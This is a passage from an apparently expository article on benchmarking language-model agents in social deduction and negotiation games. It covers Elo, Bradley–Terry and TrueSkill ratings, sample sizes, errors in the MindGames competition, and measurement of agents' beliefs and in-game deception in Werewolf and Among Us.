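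Paired random seeds apply the same idea to two agents that never meet. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as who gets which role. The tester plays each seed once with agent A in a given seat and once with agent B there, keeping the other players the same. Only the seeds on which A and B get different results help tell them apart. The seed doesn't fix what the models say, though, so two games that start identically soon diverge. This happened in the poker matches too, where the same deals led to different situations because the models acted differently.

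### Keeping hidden information hidden

If a villager's prompt contains the wolves' night chat, the game no longer tests whether the villager can infer who the wolves are. To prevent this, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' engine attaches a list of permitted viewers to every event and filters the log before building each player's prompt. He and colleagues mark every message as public, visible to one team, or private to one agent. A tester can check such a system by searching the saved prompts for roles and messages that the player should not see.

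Agents can also leak information through their own output. *MINDGAMES*, the report on a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes mafia agents whose private reasoning appeared in their public messages and revealed who their teammates were. Some competing teams fixed this by having the model write its reasoning in a marked block, which the software removed before the other players saw the message.

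A leak like this is a fault in the software and should not count against the player, unlike a slip in play, which shows a weakness of the player itself. For example, in a Werewolf benchmark by Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, Kimi-K2 was playing a wolf and mentioned in public whom the wolves had attacked that night, which only the wolves and the witch could have known. When another player pointed this out, Kimi-K2 claimed to be the witch.

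### What a rating predicts

Raw win rates are hard to compare when agents have met different opponents. A skill rating corrects for this by giving more credit for beating strong opponents. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

For example, suppose A is 430 points ahead, a gap of a size that occurs in ratings for Blood on the Clocktower.

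1. The exponent is −430/400, or −1.075.
2. 10 to the power −1.075 is about 0.084.
3. 1/1.084 is about 0.92, so A should win about 92% of the time.

A rating gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated agent an expected score of 64%, and a gap of 200 gives it 76%. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change these predictions, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with the other ratings.

Chess federations update Elo ratings periodically as new results come in. Most of the benchmarks here instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but finds the ratings that best explain all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. To see how certain the ratings are, a tester can use a bootstrap, which means drawing a random sample of the games, recomputing the ratings and repeating this many times. The spread of the recomputed ratings shows how much the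 ratings could have varied by chance.

Shoresh and colleagues did this 200 times for eight models and 928 games. GPT-5 had the highest rating, 1603, and Mistral Small 3 the lowest, 1420. The formula turns this 183-point gap into a 74% chance that GPT-5 outscores Mistral Small 3, and Mistral Small 3 did outscore GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. This agreement is unsurprising because the ratings come from the same games. The ratings were much less useful for predicting the result of a particular game, scoring 0.67 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

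TrueSkill, the rating system used in *MINDGAMES*, stores an estimate of each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each agent starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. After a match, the system raises the winners' estimates and lowers the losers'. The change is larger if the result was surprising or if the agent's skill was still very uncertain. TrueSkill can handle teams, but a team's result provides less information about any one member. In the final stage of the competition, the top small-model agent in Colonel Blotto had an uncertainty of 1.1 after 98 games, while the top small-model agent in Secret Mafia, a six-player game, still had an uncertainty of 2.8 after 130 games.

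### How many games are enough

The standard margin of error for a win rate is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of games. If an agent wins five games out of ten, the margin is about 31 percentage points, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Comparing two agents takes more games, because both win rates are uncertain. If d is the difference the tester wants to detect, each agent needs about

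n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

games. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.05, n is 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,570.

| Difference in win rate | Games needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 20 points | about 100 |
| 30 points | about 45 |

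Paired seeds can reduce the number of games needed. The share of seeds on which the two agents get different results replaces the term 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for evenly matched sides. If their results differ on 30% of seeds, the tester needs about 940 games per agent instead of 1,570 to detect a five-point difference. If they differ on half the seeds, pairing doesn't reduce the number of games.

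The formulas also assume that the games are independent, but hands of poker in one sitting are not, because players react to what happened earlier. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore resampled whole 100-hand episodes in their bootstrap. Each model played about 180,000 hands, which was still too few to separate second place from third. The intervals were 22 to 38 big blinds per 100 hands for o3 and 15 to 39 for Grok 4.

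### Ten matches per pair in the Foaster benchmark

Foaster began with a round-robin of seven models, in which each pair played ten matches of six-player Werewolf. One model plays both wolves and the other plays the whole village, which includes a seer and a witch. The players also elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes, and the election gives them something to discuss on the first day. Foaster balances the results by role and gives each model separate Elo ratings for wolf and village play.

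The design is sound, but it uses very few games. The results grid has a cell for each combination of village model and wolf model, and each cell rests on about five matches, so a typical entry is 4–1. If every match were a coin flip, 37.5% of cells, or about 16 of the 42, would still show 4–1 or 5–0 in one direction or the other. Foaster tells readers to look at whole rows and columns, not single cells, but the same commentary describes Grok 4 as stronger in the wolf role than in the village role against particular opponents, which compares two cells.

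Combining a model's matches against all six opponents gives about 30 games per side, which is too few to rank most of the field because each win rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. In the wolf role, Kimi-K2 is rated 1168 and Grok 4 is rated 1134. With that 34-point lead, Kimi-K2 would be expected to win 55% of its games against an opponent that Grok 4 beats half the time. Confirming this difference would take roughly 1,500 games for each model.

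When GPT-5 played the wolves, the village voted out one of its own on about 93% of first days. The next highest figure was about 60%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 33-point gap is very unlikely to be luck, even with 30 games each.

Foaster calls this measure manipulation success, but it should be compared with the result of a random vote. After one death in the night, three villagers and two wolves remain, so a random vote would remove a villager 60% of the time. If nobody has died, the figure is 67%. Of these models, only GPT-5 as the wolves got villagers voted out more often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than chance, and Kimi-K2 (53%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (50%), GPT-5-mini (41%), Qwen3 (40%) and GPT-OSS (14%) did worse, which means that the villages they faced voted out wolves more often than a random vote would have.

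### Errors in the MindGames competition

The NeurIPS competition ran far more games, and its organisers checked what the resulting ratings measured. In total, 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games of Colonel Blotto, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. One division allowed only open models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and the other had no limit. During the open stage, from July to October 2025, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that the organisers kept online. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset the ratings and mostly matched the teams' agents with one another. The minimum per agent was 50 games for Secret Mafia and 30 for each of the other three games.

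Many of the final games contained errors. In Secret Mafia, 50.3% of the 882 games had at least one, usually an invalid move and sometimes an attempt to protect a dead player. The rate was 38.6% in Codenames, where the errors were illegal clues, and 8.5% in Colonel Blotto. The prisoner's dilemma games had no recorded errors, partly because the engine corrected invalid moves automatically.

The table shows the five highest-ranked Secret Mafia agents in the small-model division.

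| Team | Games | Games with its own error | Games with another player's error | Win rate | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 73.1% | 27.2 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 64.4% | 23.8 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46.2% | 18.4 |
| Phoebus | 122 | 11 | 121 | 48.4% | 12.5 |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 13.6% | 6.1 |

Other players made errors in 129 of the 130 games RLGaming's agent played, and an opponent's fatal error ended 61 of those games. *MINDGAMES* uses the term "error-survival confound" for this problem, in which a rating rises because opponents make illegal moves rather than because the rated agent plays well.

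Two invalid votes can decide a game. Secret Mafia starts with two mafiosi and four other players. If the mafia kills one player on the first night, and the engine removes a villager the next day for casting two invalid votes in a row, two mafiosi face two others. The mafia wins as soon as the sides are equal, so it has won without deceiving anybody. The games that broke off lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game.

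The published counts suggest that a single agent caused many of the errors. Seven agents from the small-model division qualified in Secret Mafia, and their game counts add up to 798, exactly the number of seats in 133 six-player games. The agent from Order of the Phoenix made errors in 111 of its 132 games, and if the seven played only one another, it was in nearly every game. Without this division, the error rate in Secret Mafia is about 42%, which is still high but far below 129 in 130.

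The confound also can't explain the whole ranking. Odyssean's agent made no errors and won 46% of its games, while RLGaming's made four and won 73%. A gap of 27 percentage points over more than 100 games each is unlikely to be luck. Something else about RLGaming's agent helped it win, but so many games were cut short that it may not have been skill at deduction. The nine-point gap between RLGaming and Tungsten could easily be luck.

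*MINDGAMES* treats Colonel Blotto as a relatively clean game, and the top three agents in the small-model division did make no errors there, while their opponents made only six in total. Lower in the ranking, forfeits could account for almost all of an agent's wins. Corleone's agent ranked fourth with a win rate of 39.9% over 183 games, or 73 wins. Its opponents forfeited 71 of those games, so it won only two of the 112 that both sides played to the end. The forfeits match the record of the fifth-ranked agent, which broke the rules in 77 of its 79 games.

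### Warning signs and misleading totals

*MINDGAMES* proposes two warning signs for any competition of this kind: an error rate above about 30% of games, and a median broken-off game that ends before half the expected length. When both are present, a high rank suggests that the agent survives other agents' failures. Secret Mafia shows both signs, though the published figure for game length is a mean, not a median. Codenames exceeds the error threshold, but its broken-off games lasted for a larger share of their normal length, and the organisers think its rankings reflect a mixture of skill and rule-following.

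The thresholds are rules of thumb. The organisers derived them from these four games and showed only that they reproduce the order of reliability in the same four. Corleone's record shows that an agent's win rate can be misleading even in a game that passes both checks, so a benchmark should also report how many of each agent's wins came from forfeits.

TrueSkill and total reward sometimes disagreed too. The organisers report that small-model agents in Secret Mafia had positive TrueSkill ratings despite total rewards near zero, while agents in the unlimited division had higher rewards and lower ratings. They attribute part of this to the error-survival confound. The positive ratings are weak evidence for that explanation, because every agent starts at 25, so one that has dropped to 18 still has a positive rating.

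A more important reason is that the two divisions were different pools. In the unlimited division, Phoebus's best agent won 82.7% of its games and had a rating of 13.9, and another agent won 75% and had a rating of 3.2. RLGaming's small model, in the other division, had a rating about twice as high as the Phoebus agent's. Ranking the three by rating would put RLGaming's model above both agents, though it won a smaller share of its games (73.1%). Neither ratings nor win rates can be used to tell which agent would win if they met.

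An agent's win rate can also depend on the roles it plays. To measure the advantage of a role, the organisers took an agent's win rate in that role and subtracted its average win rate over all roles. In Secret Mafia, the mafia role was consistently above average, while detectives, doctors and villagers tended to be below it. In Codenames, the differences were close to zero. In one team's own Secret Mafia tests, versions of its agent won 88% to 96% of games on the mafia side, but 16% to 60% on the village side.

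### Frozen opponents and results by role

To keep the pool from changing, the organisers released frozen reference agents from the small-model division, chosen for high ratings and few errors. Three play Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four play Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them on a fixed schedule that rotates seats and opponents. Only the new agent's rating changes, so researchers working separately can compare their results. The software also reports win rates by role and counts each side's errors.

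The schedule is short by the standards of the table above. Its 96 games of Secret Mafia give a margin of error of 10 points either way, and the other games give margins of 16 to 18. The agent is in the mafia in about a third of the Secret Mafia games, so the margin for that role is about 17. There are only five different agents for six seats, so one reference agent has to fill two. The reference agents are also small models from 2025, so a strong model from late 2026 may beat all of them, in which case the results would be little help in judging how strong it is.

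Reporting results by role takes fewer resources and often reveals more. He et al. rate each model separately on the majority side and in the secret minority. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini had the best majority rating of the ten models, 1296, but a middling spy rating of 1076. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar spy rating, 1050, but the worst majority rating, 603. Averaging each model's two ratings would hide that almost all of the difference between these models is in the majority role.

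Some of a gap like this can come from the game itself. He and colleagues therefore also calculate the gap when every player moves at random, which shows how uneven the rules are without any skill involved. Their ratings for single games are fairly rough because each model played most games only 54 times, which leaves a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a win rate. The weakest model overall, Qwen3-1.7B, came first in three games. This may reflect real differences between the skills involved, as they argue, but with 18 competitive games and so few matches in each, some unexpected winners are likely by chance.

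Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had far more data, with 31,472 games of Werewolf, and used a method that splits each model's rating into contributions from the wolf, seer, doctor and villager roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse as the seer, who has to pass on private information without looking suspicious. The method ranked the models in much the same order overall as Elo-style ratings, but separated the top models more clearly.

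### Comparing single decisions with skilled players

Even a role-balanced win rate measures a player by the whole team's result. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player can make bad decisions and still win because of strong teammates, and that a wolf can survive by echoing the good side while contributing little. The paper instead compares a model's individual decisions with those of skilled people.

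The test material comes from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, and covers more than 80 games with 48 players, over 100 hours of play. Annotators marked the decisive moments of each game's most valuable player. At each of these moments, a model receives the rules, the public events and the speeches so far, and chooses among nine possible answers. The correct answer paraphrases what the player did. Random guessing would score 11%. In a separate test, the model casts a vote and lists the players it believes are on the other side. The researchers compare its vote with the human player's and its list with the true roles.

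The table gives results for six of the 15 models.

| Model | Nine-way questions | Same vote as the human player | Accuracy in naming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.8% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 31.7% | 36.4% | 49.6% |

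Eight of the 15 models scored below 50% on the nine-way questions. GPT-5-nano scored almost three times the guessing rate, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. Models generally did well at choosing persuasive statements and worse at reasoning about deception or weighing alternative actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 87.7% on persuasion, 69.5% on deception and 63.7% on alternatives. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

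Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of more than ten points on the nine-way questions also needs some caution, because Song and colleagues used that model to write the questions and the wrong answers. A model may find its own wrong answers easier to spot. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came first on votes, which did not require written options.

The human choices are also an imperfect answer key, because another option might have worked just as well and skilled players often disagree. Testing a second group of skilled players on the same questions would show how high a score to expect from good play. The final result also still influences the scores, because the reference player for the voting test always comes from the winning side, and some winners were lucky. Still, the method scores every decision instead of giving one result per game, and a bad teammate can't affect those scores.

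The models rank differently in the last two columns of the table. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed most often with the human player's vote, but GPT-5 was the most accurate at naming opponents. DeepSeek-R1 voted with the human player 64% of the time but scored only 43% on naming opponents. Votes are an unreliable guide to what an agent believes, because it can reach the right vote by following a convincing speaker, or vote against its own suspicions to mislead the other players.

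## Measuring what an agent believes about other players

Votes are an unreliable guide to an agent's beliefs, so a tester has to ask about those beliefs directly. *MINDGAMES* argues that written tests such as false-belief tasks can't capture how an agent reasons about others who respond to it over a long interaction. Researchers can instead question agents about the other players in a game and compare the answers with those players' true roles.

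### When and how to ask

A single answer at voting time, as in LLMArena's word-guessing test, reflects everything the agent has seen and heard. To find out what changed an agent's mind, a tester has to question it before and after an event, which can be a whole meeting or a single message. Shorter intervals make it easier to tell who caused a change, but they require more questions.

The simplest method is to have the agent write down a probability for each other player. The agent may not answer sincerely, since an impostor posing as a crewmate might keep up the act when the tester questions it.

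The alternative is to use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. The tester asks "Is player 3 the impostor?" and looks at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. If these are 0.12 and 0.28, the belief is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.28), or 0.30. This method gives the model no chance to reason before answering and works only if the provider discloses the probabilities.

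The two methods can give very different answers. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) collected 78,838 pairs of stated and token probabilities from 11 open-weight models playing Among Us. The correlation between them was only +0.34. The stated probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the token probabilities were more often between 0.2 and 0.5. Testers can also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent by adding them up. If a crewmate knows that two of the other players are impostors, the probabilities it gives for each other player being an impostor should sum to two.

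Asking an agent about its beliefs can also change how it plays, since the question could prompt the kind of reasoning that improved play in Clocktower Radio's games. Testers can guard against this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation and deleting the answer, so that the agent in the game never sees the question. They can also wait until the game is over, then rebuild what a player knew at a given moment and ask about that. Testers who ask during play can also run some games without questions and compare the results.

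### Scoring the answers

The Brier score measures how far an agent's probabilities are from the truth. For each other player, the tester takes the agent's stated probability that the player is an impostor, subtracts 1 if the player is an impostor or 0 if not, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

Suppose a crewmate faces four other players, one of whom is the impostor. It gives the impostor a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.03. A crewmate with no information would give each player 0.25 and score 0.1875. This is the baseline, and lower scores are better. The baseline depends on the number of impostors.

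An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the players it gives a 0.7 probability of being an impostor are impostors. Testers sort the predictions into bins, compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual share of impostors, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. This weighted average is called the expected calibration error. Suppose an agent gives 100 players a probability of 0.9, and 60 of them are impostors. It gives another 300 players a probability of 0.1, and 30 of them are impostors. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.075.

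An agent can be well calibrated without being able to detect impostors. If a quarter of the other players are impostors, a crewmate who assigns each of them a 0.25 probability of being one is perfectly calibrated over many games, but has no basis for choosing whom to vote for.

### The eight metrics of AmongUs-X

Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, records beliefs twice in each meeting, once before anyone speaks and once just before the vote. It covers 21 models and 8,718 games with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Of these, 1,920 were self-play, and in the other 6,798 one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors.

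Besides beliefs, the software records whom each agent intends to vote for, which rooms it visited and which rooms it claims to have visited. Eight metrics come from these records.

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's beliefs |
| Deceptive efficacy | Crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor before the meeting, minus their average suspicion of it afterwards |
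| Social influence | How much the other players' average voting intentions change during the meeting, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap) |
| Belief volatility | The same measure of change, applied to one agent's beliefs |
| Faction consensus | How concentrated one side's intended votes are, from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (all on one target) |
| Alibi grounding | The number of rooms an agent both claimed and visited, divided by the number it claimed or visited |
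| Zero-shot coordination | The square root of the distance between teammates' rooms (as a share of the map's width) times the overlap between the rooms they claim |
| Objective viability | The harmonic mean of the share of the game an agent survived and its progress (tasks completed, or crewmates killed) |

Some of these metrics don't isolate what their names suggest. Social influence compares everyone else's voting intentions before and after the meeting, so a player who stays silent while another persuades the group also gets a high score. Alibi grounding penalises honest players for leaving things out, so a crewmate who visited five rooms and truthfully mentions two of them scores 0.4.

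### Detection and deception in AmongUs-X

Mirakhor writes that in self-play "detection is solved but deception is not". The table gives the averages for each type of game, along with the detection score of a crewmate who knows only the number of impostors and gives everyone the same probability of being one.

| Crewmates and impostors | Crewmate wins | Detection | Detection without any evidence | Deceptive efficacy |
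|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| 5 and 1 | 92.3% | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| 4 and 2 | 45.6% | 0.75 | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| 5 and 2 | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.05 |

In the games with two impostors, the models detected impostors no better than a crewmate without any evidence would. They did better than that with one impostor, but by much less than a score of 0.87 or 0.88 suggests. The fourth column is based on the numbers of players at the start of the game. Using the share of impostors among the players the open-weight models were asked about instead gives almost the same values.

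Larger models were better at detection but not at deception. Open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters averaged 0.80 for detection, those with 8 billion 0.79, and those with 26 to 70 billion 0.83. The smaller and larger closed models averaged 0.83 and 0.84. Deceptive efficacy was −0.05, −0.03 and −0.10 for the three open-weight groups, and −0.08 and −0.10 for the closed ones. In self-play, however, a large model's impostors face crewmates who are copies of the same model and therefore harder to deceive. Games between different models are a better test, and there too Mirakhor found that detection improved with size while deception did not.

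All 21 models had negative deceptive efficacy in self-play, which means that crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostors after a meeting than before it. Crewmates share evidence in meetings, which can raise suspicion of an impostor however well it speaks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the impostors' lies backfired. The software makes lying harder by checking claims about who was where and putting a warning in listeners' prompts when it detects a lie, but it also helps the impostor by choosing an alibi and offering three possible lies. A tester could measure the effect of the impostor's words more directly by replaying a meeting without the impostor's statements and comparing the crewmates' suspicion.

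### Do ratings track the two skills?

For the games between different models, Mirakhor gave each model a crewmate rating and an impostor rating based on its win rate in each role. Across 20 models, crewmate ratings correlated with detection at +0.81. Impostor ratings correlated with deceptive efficacy at only +0.22, and with objective viability at +0.47. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins and losses cannot measure deception, because impostors can win by killing efficiently and surviving.

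The +0.81 correlation for crewmates is less reliable than it looks, because the ratings are not adjusted for which opponents each model faced, and the models did not all face the same ones. With Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill ratings, the correlations with detection were only +0.44 and +0.48.

For impostors, the correlation with deceptive efficacy was low under all three systems (+0.22, +0.19 and +0.17). But 20 models are too few to establish that the true correlation is low, since a standard 95% interval around +0.22 runs from about −0.25 to +0.60. Mirakhor's interval, −0.10 to +0.42, is narrower because it accounts for chance in the games and meetings but not in the choice of models.

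In self-play, the correlation between impostor win rate and deceptive efficacy was much higher, at +0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as flat. This could be due to weak crewmates. If a model is bad at detection, its impostors face less suspicion and win more often, even if they are no better at lying.

The correlation with objective viability is also less informative than it looks. An impostor's score on that metric depends on its kills, and impostors usually win by killing crewmates, so some correlation is almost inevitable.

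An earlier experiment fits the idea that impostors don't win by deceiving. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely told outright lies. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but this was not reliably linked to winning. Impostors won more of these games than crewmates, whereas crewmates won 74% of the self-play games in AmongUs-X. Milkowski and Weninger classified what agents said but did not measure what listeners believed, so we can't tell from their results whether the vague answers reduced suspicion.

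### A problem with the calibration result

Mirakhor reports in a thesis that the agents' beliefs were very well calibrated in games between different models, with an expected calibration error of 0.009 for stated probabilities and 0.012 for token probabilities. In self-play the errors were much larger, at 0.106 and 0.273, which Mirakhor attributes to small samples.

The self-play figures are probably more reliable than those from games between different models. In the data from the mixed games, impostors make up only 2% to 6% of the players that agents judged, depending on the model making the judgement, but the rules imply 20% to 40%. These data also contain about 620 predictions per game, compared with 60 for the open-weight models in self-play. Nearly all of the extra predictions must concern players who are not impostors, which suggests duplicate or filler entries. With so few impostors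 in the data, an agent that gave every player a zero probability of being an impostor would also have a tiny calibration error, about 0.02 on the data for most of the open-weight models.

Small samples can't explain the self-play errors either, since the pooled data contain tens of thousands of predictions. Stated probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average and token probabilities by 27. Mirakhor considers token probabilities closer to what a model really believes, but in these games they were less accurate about who the impostors were.

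### How an accusation should change a belief

AmongUs-X measures how beliefs change over a whole meeting, while *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of single messages. Seven open-weight models first played 200 games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and three villagers. Claude Opus 4.6 then found 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 messages, and their labels matched Claude's on 144.

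For each message, Yang and colleagues picked one or two surviving players from the village side and reconstructed what those players knew just before it was sent. They gave this history to the model under test and asked it to rate the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). They then showed the model the message and its earlier answers, and asked how far the message had shifted its belief about each player, again from −3 to +3. The games were already over, so the questions could not affect play.

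Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, an accusation made the models more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was a wolf. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to weigh a message's content against how much they trust its source.

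Working out what a careful player would do helps us judge whether such a shift is a mistake. Suppose an ordinary villager in a seven-player game with two wolves sees player A accuse player B and has no other evidence. Wolves never accuse each other and otherwise choose targets at random. In the first version, villagers also accuse at random.

1. Before the accusation, there are four possibilities. A and B are both wolves with probability 1/15, only A is a wolf with probability 4/15, only B is a wolf with probability 4/15, and neither is a wolf with probability 6/15. The chance that B is a wolf is 5/15, or 0.33.
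2. If A is a wolf, it never accuses its partner and picks each of the five village players with probability 1/5. If A is a villager, it picks each of the other six players with probability 1/6.
3. Multiplying the probabilities from steps 1 and 2 gives 0 for two wolves, 0.053 for only A, 0.044 for only B and 0.067 for neither.
4. The chance that B is a wolf is now 0.044/(0.053 + 0.044 + 0.067), or 0.27.

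The accusation should therefore make the observer slightly less suspicious of B. Now suppose that villagers have some skill and are three times as likely to pick a given wolf as a given villager. A villager then picks each wolf with probability 3/10 and each other villager with probability 1/10. The last three numbers in step 3 become 0.053, 0.080 and 0.040, and the chance that B is a wolf rises to 0.46. The accusation should leave the observer's suspicion of B unchanged if villagers are about 1.44 times as likely to pick a given wolf as a given villager, and increase it if the ratio is higher.

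The right shift also depends on how much the observer trusted A beforehand. The table keeps the factor of three and varies that trust.

| Chance that A is a wolf, before the accusation | Chance that B is a wolf, before | Chance that B is a wolf, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The observer never uses A's true team in this calculation, because it can't see which team A is on. If a villager and a wolf each accuse someone and look equally trustworthy, the observer should react to both in the same way.

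### What the models did

The next table gives the average shifts in suspicion after direct accusations. Positive numbers mean more suspicion. The last row shows Yang and colleagues' preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Models | Villager accuses: shift for target | Villager accuses: shift for accuser | Wolf accuses: shift for target | Wolf accuses: shift for accuser |
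|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.94 | −0.54 | 0.70 | −0.47 |
| 5–9 billion | 1.03 | −0.75 | 0.88 | −0.73 |
| 10–29 billion | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| 30 billion and above | 0.96 | −0.44 | 0.66 | −0.08 |
| All 40 open-weight configurations | 0.98 | −0.51 | 0.74 | −0.34 |
| Six closed models | 0.52 | −0.26 | −0.13 | 0.50 |

Milder expressions of suspicion had a smaller effect on the target. Across the 40 configurations, the shift was 0.49 when the speaker was a villager and 0.30 when it was a wolf.

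In these games, a shift towards the accusation was usually reasonable. Yang and colleagues' separate averages for true and false accusations imply that roughly two thirds of the village side's accusations were true. A factor of three would produce the same proportion in the worked example. Wolves accused each other in only about one case in ten.

The models' beliefs before the message also show some ability to distinguish wolves from villagers. On the seven-level scale, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true wolves 0.80 higher than true villagers. The gap was 1.31 for open-weight models with at least 30 billion parameters and 2.01 for the six closed models.

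Yang and colleagues then sorted the cases by how much the model had trusted the accuser before the message. They counted ratings of −3 or −2 as trust and +2 or +3 as distrust. The table shows how much the model's suspicion of the target shifted.

| Models | Villager accuses: trusted | Neutral | Distrusted | Wolf accuses: trusted | Neutral | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
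| 5–9 billion | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 10–29 billion | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 30 billion and above | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| All 40 open-weight configurations | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Six closed models | 0.63 | 0.35 | −0.46 | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

When the models trusted the accuser, the 40 configurations shifted by 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves. Yang and colleagues regard this as a weakness, but the worked example suggests that equal shifts may be correct. Any mistake came earlier, when the model decided to trust a wolf, and even that may have been reasonable if the wolf had given no sign of its role.

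The results for distrusted accusers are better evidence of a weakness, because most groups of open-weight models still became more suspicious of the target. In the worked example with a factor of three, an observer should become less suspicious of the target once it thinks the accuser is more than about 61% likely to be a wolf. If villagers only accused wolves, the threshold would be about 80%. A rating of +2 or +3 seems to express at least that much confidence, although nobody knows exactly what probability it corresponds to.

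The smallest models also became much less suspicious of accusers they distrusted, by 0.97 for villagers and 0.56 for wolves. In the worked example, an accusation lowers the chance that a distrusted accuser is a wolf only from 0.80 to 0.78, so a large drop is hard to justify. The procedure may have contributed to the drop, because a model that is shown its own extreme rating and asked for a shift might move back towards the middle. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing models their earlier answers could influence the results.

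The six closed models behaved much more like the careful observer. They followed accusers they trusted and moved the other way when they distrusted the accuser. They also reacted differently to wolves and villagers they had rated as neutral, with shifts for the target of 0.05 for wolves and 0.35 for villagers, so they must have found a clue in the message or history that the rating did not capture.

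Their increased suspicion of wolves who make accusations can be reasonable too. Suppose the observer is the seer and has checked B and found that B is innocent. In the second version of the example, a wolf is twice as likely as a villager to accuse B, so A's accusation raises the chance that A is a wolf from 0.40 to 0.57. Observers in this test could be seers, and the averages combine their results with those of players who had no such knowledge.

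These averages don't show whether the shifts were the right size. To test that, a researcher could ask the model for probabilities instead of ratings and compare the Brier scores before and after each message. If accusations made the scores worse on average, the model would be reacting to them badly.

### Inferring preferences from offers

Evidence from a negotiation is often easier to trust, because an offer commits the person who makes it. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out what a negotiator wants from its offers alone. Programs negotiated with each other 60 times, for up to 20 rounds each time, on five topics such as a holiday or a car. Eight language models read one side's offers and estimated how much that side valued each issue and option.

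The two classical methods used for comparison were Frequentist and Scientist. Frequentist gives an issue more weight each time its value stays the same from one offer to the next, especially early on. If a negotiator keeps asking for Paris but switches from a hotel to a hostel to a caravan, the destination gets more weight than the accommodation. Frequentist rates each option by how often it appears. Scientist compares groups of offers instead of single ones, so a random change has less effect.

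Kuru and colleagues used the estimates to rank every possible deal (240 to 625 per topic) and measured that ranking's correlation with the true ranking.

| Topic | Best language model | Average of the eight models | Frequentist | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
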